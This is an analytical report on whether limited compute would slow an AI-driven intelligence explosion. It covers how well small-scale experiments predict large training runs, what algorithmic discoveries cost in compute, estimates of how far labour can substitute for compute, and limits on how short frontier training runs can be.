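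OpenAI was predicting how one recipe would scale, but a company searching for better methods has to know which of two recipes will be better at large scale. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and checked how often the better of two collections for a small model was also better for the largest.

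Tests on a model with 150 million weights identified the right collection in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and used roughly 2 per cent of the large model's compute. Eight methods that fitted curves to results from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. If AI researchers had the same error rate on the 53 ideas in the earlier example, they would make about 11 wrong choices. Most of these would probably be close calls, where the wrong choice would matter little.

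Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project tested whether an AI agent could find changes on a small model that also improve a larger one. In March 2026, the agent spent about two days editing the training code of a 12-layer language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that reduced the loss. Karpathy reported that all of them also helped a 24-layer model, and that together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

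This is a very small version of the process an intelligence explosion would need. But the total gain was only about 1.12, and the increase in model size was small. *AutoData* (2026) lists configurations for the same code in which the 24-layer model has about five times as many weights as the 12-layer one.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no comparable record of predictions until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured how many it solved as training continued. Their curve is S-shaped, because the success rate can't rise for ever:

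R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The formula shows why a short test can pick the wrong method. Suppose two methods both start at 20 per cent and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 per cent but takes 2,500 GPU-hours to get halfway.

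| GPU-hours | Lower ceiling, faster start | Higher ceiling, slower start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 31% |
| 3,500 | 43% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |

Khatri and colleagues found that most popular adjustments changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

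The main success in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours whose results closely followed a curve fitted to the first 50,000. The paper also extended a larger mixture-of-experts model's curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These predictions extrapolate much less far than OpenAI's for GPT-4, and they forecast further training of the same model rather than a large model's results from a small one's. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Training recipes that became unstable followed their curves less closely.

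*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that predictions are highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. According to the paper, a simpler curve without a ceiling fits most training runs well because they end long before the success rate levels off. A developer who has only such runs can't be sure where the ceiling is.

Commercial runs are now much larger than these experiments. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning and saw no sign of a plateau. The run took around 7 million GPU-hours, about 70 times as many as Khatri's longest run, on slightly newer chips.

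### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion weights

Muon is an optimiser that was tried in a very small test and later used in a very large training run. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, or table of numbers, and evens out each update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it.

Keller Jordan and other participants developed Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun. In October 2024, it cut the record from about 31 minutes to 25 on eight H100s. The 25-minute run used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at the 25 per cent utilisation assumed earlier.

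Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI made two changes that Muon needed to work well in larger models. As *AdaMuon* (2025) explains, some weights could grow too large for the number format that stores them, so Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The entries in Muon's updates also got smaller as matrices grew, because a typical entry for an m × n matrix is about 1/√max(m, n). Moonshot multiplied the update by 0.2√max(m, n), which makes a typical entry about 0.2 at every size, similar to AdamW's. Muon and AdamW could then share one learning rate, which is useful because Muon handles only matrices and leaves the other weights to AdamW.

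Moonshot's report on its Kimi K2 model describes another problem, which appeared in a test model with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active. The scores that determine how strongly words draw on each other rose above 1,000, which can make training unstable. The company's fix, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score passes a limit. Using Muon with QK-Clip, Moonshot trained K2, which has a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion word fragments without any sudden jumps in loss. The run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times as much as the speedrun entry.

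So the basic idea still worked after a millionfold increase, and the instability showed up in a mid-sized test before the final run. But we can't learn much from K2 about how much compute Muon saved, because Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-weight model with AdamW for comparison. Estimates of the saving still come from much smaller models and conflict with each other.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. It found that many claims of a twofold speed-up came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular set-up, a better learning rate could make AdamW itself twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion weights but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continued,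 the advantage would disappear long before models reached a trillion weights.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. It attributes the different results of other experiments to settings that were carried over badly to larger models. This is plausible, because Wen's team tuned the settings thoroughly only up to about half a billion weights and extrapolated them to the largest size. But the models with the lowest speed-up in Wen's study were also trained on eight times the usual amount of text, so the two studies' results aren't quite comparable.

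A later result shows that most of an apparent gain can come from tuning. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens during training. With shared settings, it had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. After each version was tuned separately, the gain was 1.03. The small remaining advantage in loss grew by about 40 per cent as the number of active weights rose from 2 million to 15 million. Xin also used the two smaller models to predict the best settings for the largest, but the predictions were 30 to 50 per cent too high, which removed up to two fifths of that advantage. The models were very small and most results come from single runs, so the trend may not continue. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon tolerates such errors fairly well, because its best learning rate shifts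 with width but nearby values work almost as well.

Companies haven't settled the matter either. Microsoft used Muon for its 2.8-trillion-weight MAI-Base-2, while Reflection trained Beam with a relative of AdamW.

### When loss falls but usefulness doesn't follow

A model's loss, or its error in predicting text, is the easiest thing to predict, but customers care about what tasks the model can do. A gradual improvement in predicting text can lead to a sudden improvement at a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes about 1 per cent of tasks. At 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. Someone who counted only finished tasks would learn almost nothing from testing the weakest model.

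Researchers can partly solve this by measuring how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, even when it would choose another one. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues predicted which training data would be better more than 80 per cent of the time on several tests of knowledge and coding, using a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute. But on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, scores were little help in predicting this until the runs were nearly full size. The method also needs a known correct answer, so it is hard to apply to work such as a week-long research project, which can succeed in many ways.

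Test scores can depend on trivial details as well. Microsoft AI found that a model may have learned a fact but fail a multiple-choice question about it, because models often don't learn the format until they are surprisingly large. Even the invisible characters that mark the end of a line can affect a coding score. Microsoft therefore guides its pretraining mainly with loss on private collections of code, mathematics and other text.

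That choice has its own drawback, because the recipe with the lowest loss may not produce the most capable model. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a series of pretraining runs with different settings all ended within 1 per cent of the lowest loss, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the best test score. A curve fitted to much shorter runs also predicted losses about 1 per cent too high. On the first curve in the made-up example, a 1 per cent difference in loss corresponds to roughly 1.6 times as much compute. The predicted losses were all too high, however, so the errors may not have changed which settings looked best.

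Sometimes even the direction of a trend changes. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise without being misled by its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest and best model for chat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it wasn't a reasoning model and wouldn't crush benchmarks. People often cite it as a large run that disappointed, though accounts of what happened are mixed with rumour. In a video two months after the release, members of the team said that they had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and felt they had succeeded. They also described faults that were rare in small runs but became serious at full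 size.

According to one rumour, GPT-4.5's loss was good but it performed poorly on useful tasks. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this or published the loss curve. It charged developers 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025 because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks. So the run may well have met its technical target and still not been worth its price. It is poor evidence that predictions of loss fail, but it suggests that a company can't tell from such predictions whether a model will be worth building.

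Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion weights, may be a clearer disappointment. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the model's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

### What a company can know before the large run

A company can usually tell in advance that a change to the model's structure, optimiser or data will reduce pretraining loss, if the gain exceeds a few per cent and the test models at each size are well tuned. It is less sure how large the gain will be, which matters a great deal when it combines many discoveries, as in the earlier example of 53 ideas. Testing all the changes together in progressively larger models would reveal most of any shortfall. Reflection's largest test used only about a fifteenth of the final run's compute.

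A company can find many instabilities in smaller runs, as Moonshot did, although faults that depend on tens of thousands of chips working together may appear only in the final run. With reinforcement learning, the first half of a run can predict the second half fairly well, at least in mathematics. The company can therefore stop a bad run early, but it has to start the run to find out whether it is going badly.

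Large runs are hardest to replace for abilities that smaller models don't have at all. If no existing model can carry out a month-long research project, researchers can measure how well models do on shorter projects and hope that the trend continues. AIs doing this research might choose better measurements than people do, but they would still have to train the larger model to find out whether it can do the month-long project.

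## How much compute the search for better methods uses

A company that trusts the results of its small runs still has to spend compute on all of them, including the ones that fail. If its stock of chips is fixed, the total compute these runs need limits how fast AI researchers could search for better methods, even if each run needs little. Outsiders have estimated this total from research papers, company accounts, and how companies divide their money between chips and staff.

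### What published discoveries cost

For *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. He added up the compute for every model trained in the papers that introduced these methods, including models trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded how much hardware the researchers had. The table gives some of his results, with the hardware converted to H100s.

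| Method | What it does | FLOP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each word draw directly on other words | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| RoPE | Tells the model how far apart words are | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| FlashAttention | Makes chips wait less for data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | Spreads a long text over many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
| ZeRO | Divides the optimiser's records among chips | Negligible | 50 |
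| Chinchilla | Balances model size and training text | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what a model rereads as it writes | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

The FLOP used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4), excluding methods that took negligible compute. The speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, because the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year. But the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a typical published discovery has used a shrinking fraction of a frontier run's compute. If Barnett's trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is far more than most universities have access to, but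 10²⁴ FLOP is only a five-hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and also about half with no more than eight H100s.

The two caps rule out different methods. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they perform the same calculations as before but faster, or spread over more chips. Researchers can check such a method without training a whole model, but they may need hundreds of chips for a short time, so a cap on hardware rules out many of these methods even though a cap on FLOP does not. Based on the figures in Barnett's full list, only about 14 of the 36 fit under both caps.

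The result for eight H100s is also less certain, because 13 of the methods have no hardware figure, and 12 of those took more compute than GPT-2. But a few chips can run for longer. At 25 per cent utilisation, eight H100s could have run all of Chinchilla's experiments in about 20 months.

The half of the methods that fit under the GPT-2 cap seems to have brought slightly more progress than the other half, mainly because of the transformer. This is a rough comparison based on the gains given earlier, mostly from Josephson's study. The transformer, FlashAttention and RoPE all fit under the cap, the transformer easily, and together brought about five to eight software doublings. Mixture-of-experts and Chinchilla's correction, which did not fit, together brought about five. The Chinchilla experiments used about 50 times the cap.

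Some of the methods that took a lot of compute to develop could also have been developed with less. Barnett points out that the researchers in his sample had plenty of compute, and that under a cap they would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

But Barnett's figures leave out the earlier research that each method built on and most of the compute used on failed ideas, which papers rarely report. He covered only pretraining methods in models whose developers had published the details. His findings may not hold for the closed companies with the largest training runs, or for research on reinforcement learning.

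### What the rest of the research budget buys

DeepSeek itself developed five of the methods in V3. The experiments in its papers on those methods used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or around a fifth of the compute used in V3's final training run. Company accounts, however, suggest that the search for better methods uses a lot of compute compared with the final run.

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on compute for research and training with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese and disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

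| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If DeepSeek resembled these companies, its research used roughly 15 to 45 times as much compute as its papers on the five methods account for.

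These shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share would fall to about 12 per cent. OpenAI's share depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, that run alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or almost a quarter of the $5 billion.

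The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips do less computation per dollar in research than in final runs, because they sit idle between experiments and while people fix bugs. If final runs used 30 per cent of the chips' top speed and everything else used 10 per cent, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 24 per cent of the FLOP, although they took less than 10 per cent of the money.

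The remaining 90 per cent covers artificial training data and unreleased models as well as experiments. A company may need new data for each model even if it has no new methods to test. An unreleased model may have come from a large training run, perhaps one that failed or one meant only to produce a model for teaching smaller ones.

OpenAI's spending categories don't show how much went to each. According to the press reports that Epoch AI used, the company counted $3 billion of its 2024 compute spending as training. It counted another $1 billion as research, but had spread that cost over several years, so Epoch assumed the true amount was $2 billion. Only about $500 million of the training spending went to final runs of released models. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI spent the other $2.5 billion, which would have paid for about 50 runs the size of GPT-4 at the prices and utilisation used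 earlier.

These figures give some support to the view that one or two large runs will be enough, because they suggest that the final run uses little compute compared with the search. Better research taste could then save a lot of compute. But the same figures may mean that finding good methods takes enormous amounts of compute, in which case AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting for results.

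Which of these is right depends on how large the experiments were, which the accounts don't show. At the prices in the opening example, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would buy two million small tests or about 40 near-frontier experiments. Its staff could hardly have thought up two million tests in a year, so much of the money probably went to larger runs, data or idle chips.

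The Chinese companies' budgets suggest that the search can cost much less. Z.ai spent about $190 million on everything except final runs, and MiniMax about $110 million, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion. But the Chinese companies could learn from OpenAI's discoveries and train on the outputs of leading models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If copying removed the need to search, final runs should have taken most of these companies' research budgets. Denain and Wu found that final runs took a larger share at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but nearly the same share at Z.ai, and they consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

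Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies need a lot of compute to test whether new methods work at scale. It points out that OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of it, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That doesn't prove compute was the reason, because rich companies can also hire better researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after allowing for the cost of living.

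Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That was about two thirds of its compute spending, while a year earlier the share was about half. Anthropic doesn't separate final runs from experiments, and the total is even harder to interpret because it includes Claude's work inside the company. It therefore combines the cost of experiments with the cost of the AI that designs them.

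### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

How much AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, who also worked on the Epoch study, tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. At zero, each is useless without a matching amount of the other.

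Their formula for research effort F, given compute K and labour L, is

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose γ is one half, K and L both start at 1, and AI then provides a hundred times as much labour. With σ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold and would keep rising with more labour. With σ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour can do better than double it.

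If σ is below 1, labour alone can't produce an explosion unless each discovery makes later ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires that the extra research AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

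Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using a different measure of compute. They assumed that researchers learn only from experiments that are large relative to the frontier, and counted how many of those a company can run. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, with a multiplier for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without more experiments.

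A made-up company shows how the same behaviour can give opposite answers. Its wages stay constant.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of compute | $10 | $1 |
| Units of compute in a frontier-size experiment | 1 | 1,000 |
| Price of one frontier-size experiment | $10 | $1,000 |
| Units of compute per researcher | 1 | 1,000 |
| Frontier-size experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

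The price of a unit of compute fell tenfold and the company used a thousand times as much compute, which implies a σ of 3. But the price of an experiment rose a hundredfold, and the company still ran just as many per researcher. Measuring the input in experiments therefore implies a σ of zero, because the company didn't replace any of the expensive experiments with cheaper labour.

The data can't show which measure is right, and the second result may follow largely from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

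The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, in which OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. An error in the level alone wouldn't affect the estimate, because the method relies on changes over time. But if a company once devoted a much smaller share of its compute to research than it does now, the true number of experiments has risen and the estimate is unreliable.

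The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. In one check, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 would mean that compute and labour are complements even by the first measure.

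There is some reason to prefer the second measure. If only the amount of compute mattered, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. Neither measure accounts for researchers much smarter or faster than today's, because the companies couldn't hire any.

### Whether large experiments have been holding research back

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates how much unlimited labour could speed up research for different values of σ, using the same formula with equal weights for compute and labour.

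| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If σ is 0.7, as one study found for American manufacturing, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't make AI research more than about six times faster. The later speed-ups in AI 2027, of 250 times and 2,000 times, would require a σ of at least 0.89 and 0.92 respectively.

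Davidson thinks a limit below ten is implausible and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Factory studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. A washing machine factory can't save capital by making smaller washing machines, whereas AI researchers can shrink their experiments or stop them early. Better software also lets a company run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

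A sceptic can answer that last point by saying that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and that more efficient software doesn't allow more of them if the frontier models they have to resemble grow just as fast. Davidson replied that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed down, and it hadn't.

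A critic objected online that a single company can keep running as many experiments as before, even if the world as a whole can't. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on a final training run and now spends $100 million. If its experiment budget has also grown a hundredfold, it can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run, for half the cost of that run. Davidson suspected that companies' largest runs had grown faster than their computing power, but he wasn't confident.

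Later figures support the critic, at least for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The largest training runs would have grown 25-fold in the same time if they grew fivefold a year. If OpenAI had kept a constant share of its chips on research, it could have run about a third fewer near-frontier experiments, a drop too small to show clearly in measurements of software progress. OpenAI's runs may also have grown more slowly than fivefold a year. A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably still goes to uses other than frontier AI.

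Steady progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. Companies hired many more researchers during those ten years, which could have made up for a shortage of experiments. Scale-dependent improvements could also have kept measured progress steady even if researchers were making fewer discoveries. Given Davidson's argument, a shortage of near-frontier experiments probably didn't strictly limit progress, but it may still have slowed it.

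He is unsure, giving a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI will at some point increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little at first and much more once the companies have used up the easy ways to get more out of each experiment.

The length of the search therefore depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. The 870,000 chips that OpenAI may have had for research at the end of 2025 could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 25 per cent utilisation. The earlier example required two runs for each of 5,300 ideas. If every run had to be 1 per cent of the size of a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the search would take those chips almost eight years. If 0.1 per cent were enough, it would take about nine months.

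## How long a large run takes and how short it could become

Once a company has found better methods, it still has to train the model that uses them. The largest pretraining runs since 2023 have each taken about three months, according to some of Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Released | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 15 days |
| PaLM | 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 100 days |
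| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 days |

Grok 3's training run used roughly 20 times as much compute as GPT-4's and took slightly less time, so companies have used their extra chips to make runs larger rather than shorter. That may continue, since Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive expects a coming training run to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as the run for GPT-6 Astra.

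Based on 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run would have lasted about seven months by September 2026. Infobae's unsourced figure of 90 to 120 days for Astra is about half that. Much of the growth came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the longest runs may have stopped getting longer.

Reinforcement learning adds to this time, and companies publish even less about it. Reflection's run for Beam took four weeks. Some older game-playing systems took longer, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar (44 days) and OpenAI Five (296 days).

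### Why fast progress favours short runs

If a company has to finish a model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best time to start in *The longest training run*.

Let the efficiency of methods grow at a constant rate g, so that it rises by a factor of e^(gt) over a time t. A run of length L uses the methods available L before the deadline, which are less efficient than the newest ones by a factor of e^(gL). The run's physical compute is proportional to L, so

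effective compute ∝ L · e^(−gL)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − gL) · e^(−gL), so effective compute is greatest at L = 1/g, where the slope is zero.

If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1 per year, and the best run length is about 11 months. If efficiency doubles every 30 days, g is ln 2 divided by 30, or about 0.023 per day, and the best run length is about 43 days. In general, the best length is about 1.44 times the doubling time. The last column of the table shows the result for a company that keeps using the 117-day run from the opening example.

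| Growth in efficiency | Best length | Effective compute of a 117-day run, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 11 months | 67% |
| Doubles every 90 days | 130 days | 99% |
| Doubles every 30 days | 43 days | 49% |
| Doubles every week | 10 days | 0.03% |

A run of half the best length still reaches 82 per cent of the greatest possible effective compute, so a company in a hurry would probably choose a shorter run than the formula suggests.

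Better hardware is also a reason to wait, and its growth rate can be added to g. Epoch AI assumes that each year efficiency triples and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. This gives a best length of 8.6 months, which is why Epoch considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic. Its range for this limit is 6 to 14 months, and it expects the trend in training time to reach the limit around May 2027. In a software intelligence explosion, only the growth in software matters.

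A company can add new chips to a run that has already started, so growing budgets are less of a reason to delay starting a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that allows for this. With their original growth rates, which assumed slower software progress, it raises the best run length from 6.5 months to 10.2.

The basic formula also assumes that nobody can improve the methods during the run. A commenter under *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save a run's progress and can resume it with a better learning method, much as OpenAI Five's team did. If half of the efficiency growth came from changes that a company could make mid-run, the best length in the monthly-doubling case would rise from 43 days to 60.

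Companies don't usually work to a fixed date either. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, and the run closest to the best length will have the most effective compute when it finishes. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found past runs consistent with all but the shortest of the theory's limits, but found no support for the model behind those limits. So the formula is better for ruling out very long runs than for predicting how long companies will train.

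### Less compute or more chips

The simplest way to shorten a run is to make it smaller. A run with half the compute on the same chips would take 58 days instead of 117, but would produce a less capable model. Gundlach's team measured an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, which implies that halving the compute would raise the avoidable part of the loss by about 7 per cent. A run a tenth of the original size would take 12 days and raise the avoidable loss by about 24 per cent.

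Whether that is a good trade depends on how fast methods are improving. One software doubling makes up for halving the compute, and it takes many months at the historical pace but only one month in the fast case above. Companies already make such trades for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more compute, but probably chose not to because competitors were close and a larger run would have taken longer.

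The alternative is to keep the run the same size and use more chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. If one run could use the whole site as efficiently as many separate runs do, a run of that size would take about 32 hours instead of 95 days.

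OpenAI's estimated 870,000 research chips could do the 117-day run in 27 days, but all experiments would have to stop for those 27 days.

### Limits on spreading out a run

Chips that share a run have to exchange results, and this takes up more of their time as each chip's piece of the work gets smaller. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Halving every dimension of a multiplication leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that an H100 will sit idle part of the time unless it does about 300 multiplications for every byte it fetches from memory.

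A company can give the chips more work at once by enlarging the batch, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. But a larger batch only makes each update more accurate, and this helps less and less as the batch grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 in which an update at the critical batch size makes half of the greatest possible progress. Doubling that batch size raises the share to two thirds, so the company pays for twice as much compute per update and gets a third more progress.

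The updates have to happen one after another, because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. Within each update, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 100 blocks of layers, a batch of 4 million word fragments and an unavoidable delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication. By their formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about ten million updates of at least 3.6 milliseconds each, so it would take at least about ten hours, however many chips it used.

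Long before that point, the chips would be idle most of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100s starts to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cannot exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Both limits grow with the square of the run's length, which gives these approximate figures for shorter runs.

| Length of run | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
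|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 43 days | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

By the same calculation, a run the size of Grok 4's could be done efficiently in as little as two weeks. That would require about 1.6 million H100s, nearly as many as OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. So for a run of this size, a company would probably run out of chips before communication between them became a serious problem.

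Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say these limits could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, which would change the length of the shortest efficient run by a factor of 3 to 10. The limits also don't account for chip failures. But there is some experimental evidence that large runs can be spread efficiently across many chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) increased the hardware training a model with 220 billion weights 32-fold, from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles, and lost only about 10 per cent in efficiency. Frontier runs still use far more chips than that.

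Better methods could raise the limits considerably. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the best batch size grows faster with compute than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. If that is right, the limit for an efficient three-month run rises from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 3 × 10³³, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit. AI researchers could look for such methods without new hardware, but faster connections between chips would have to be manufactured.

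### Waiting for the slowest attempt

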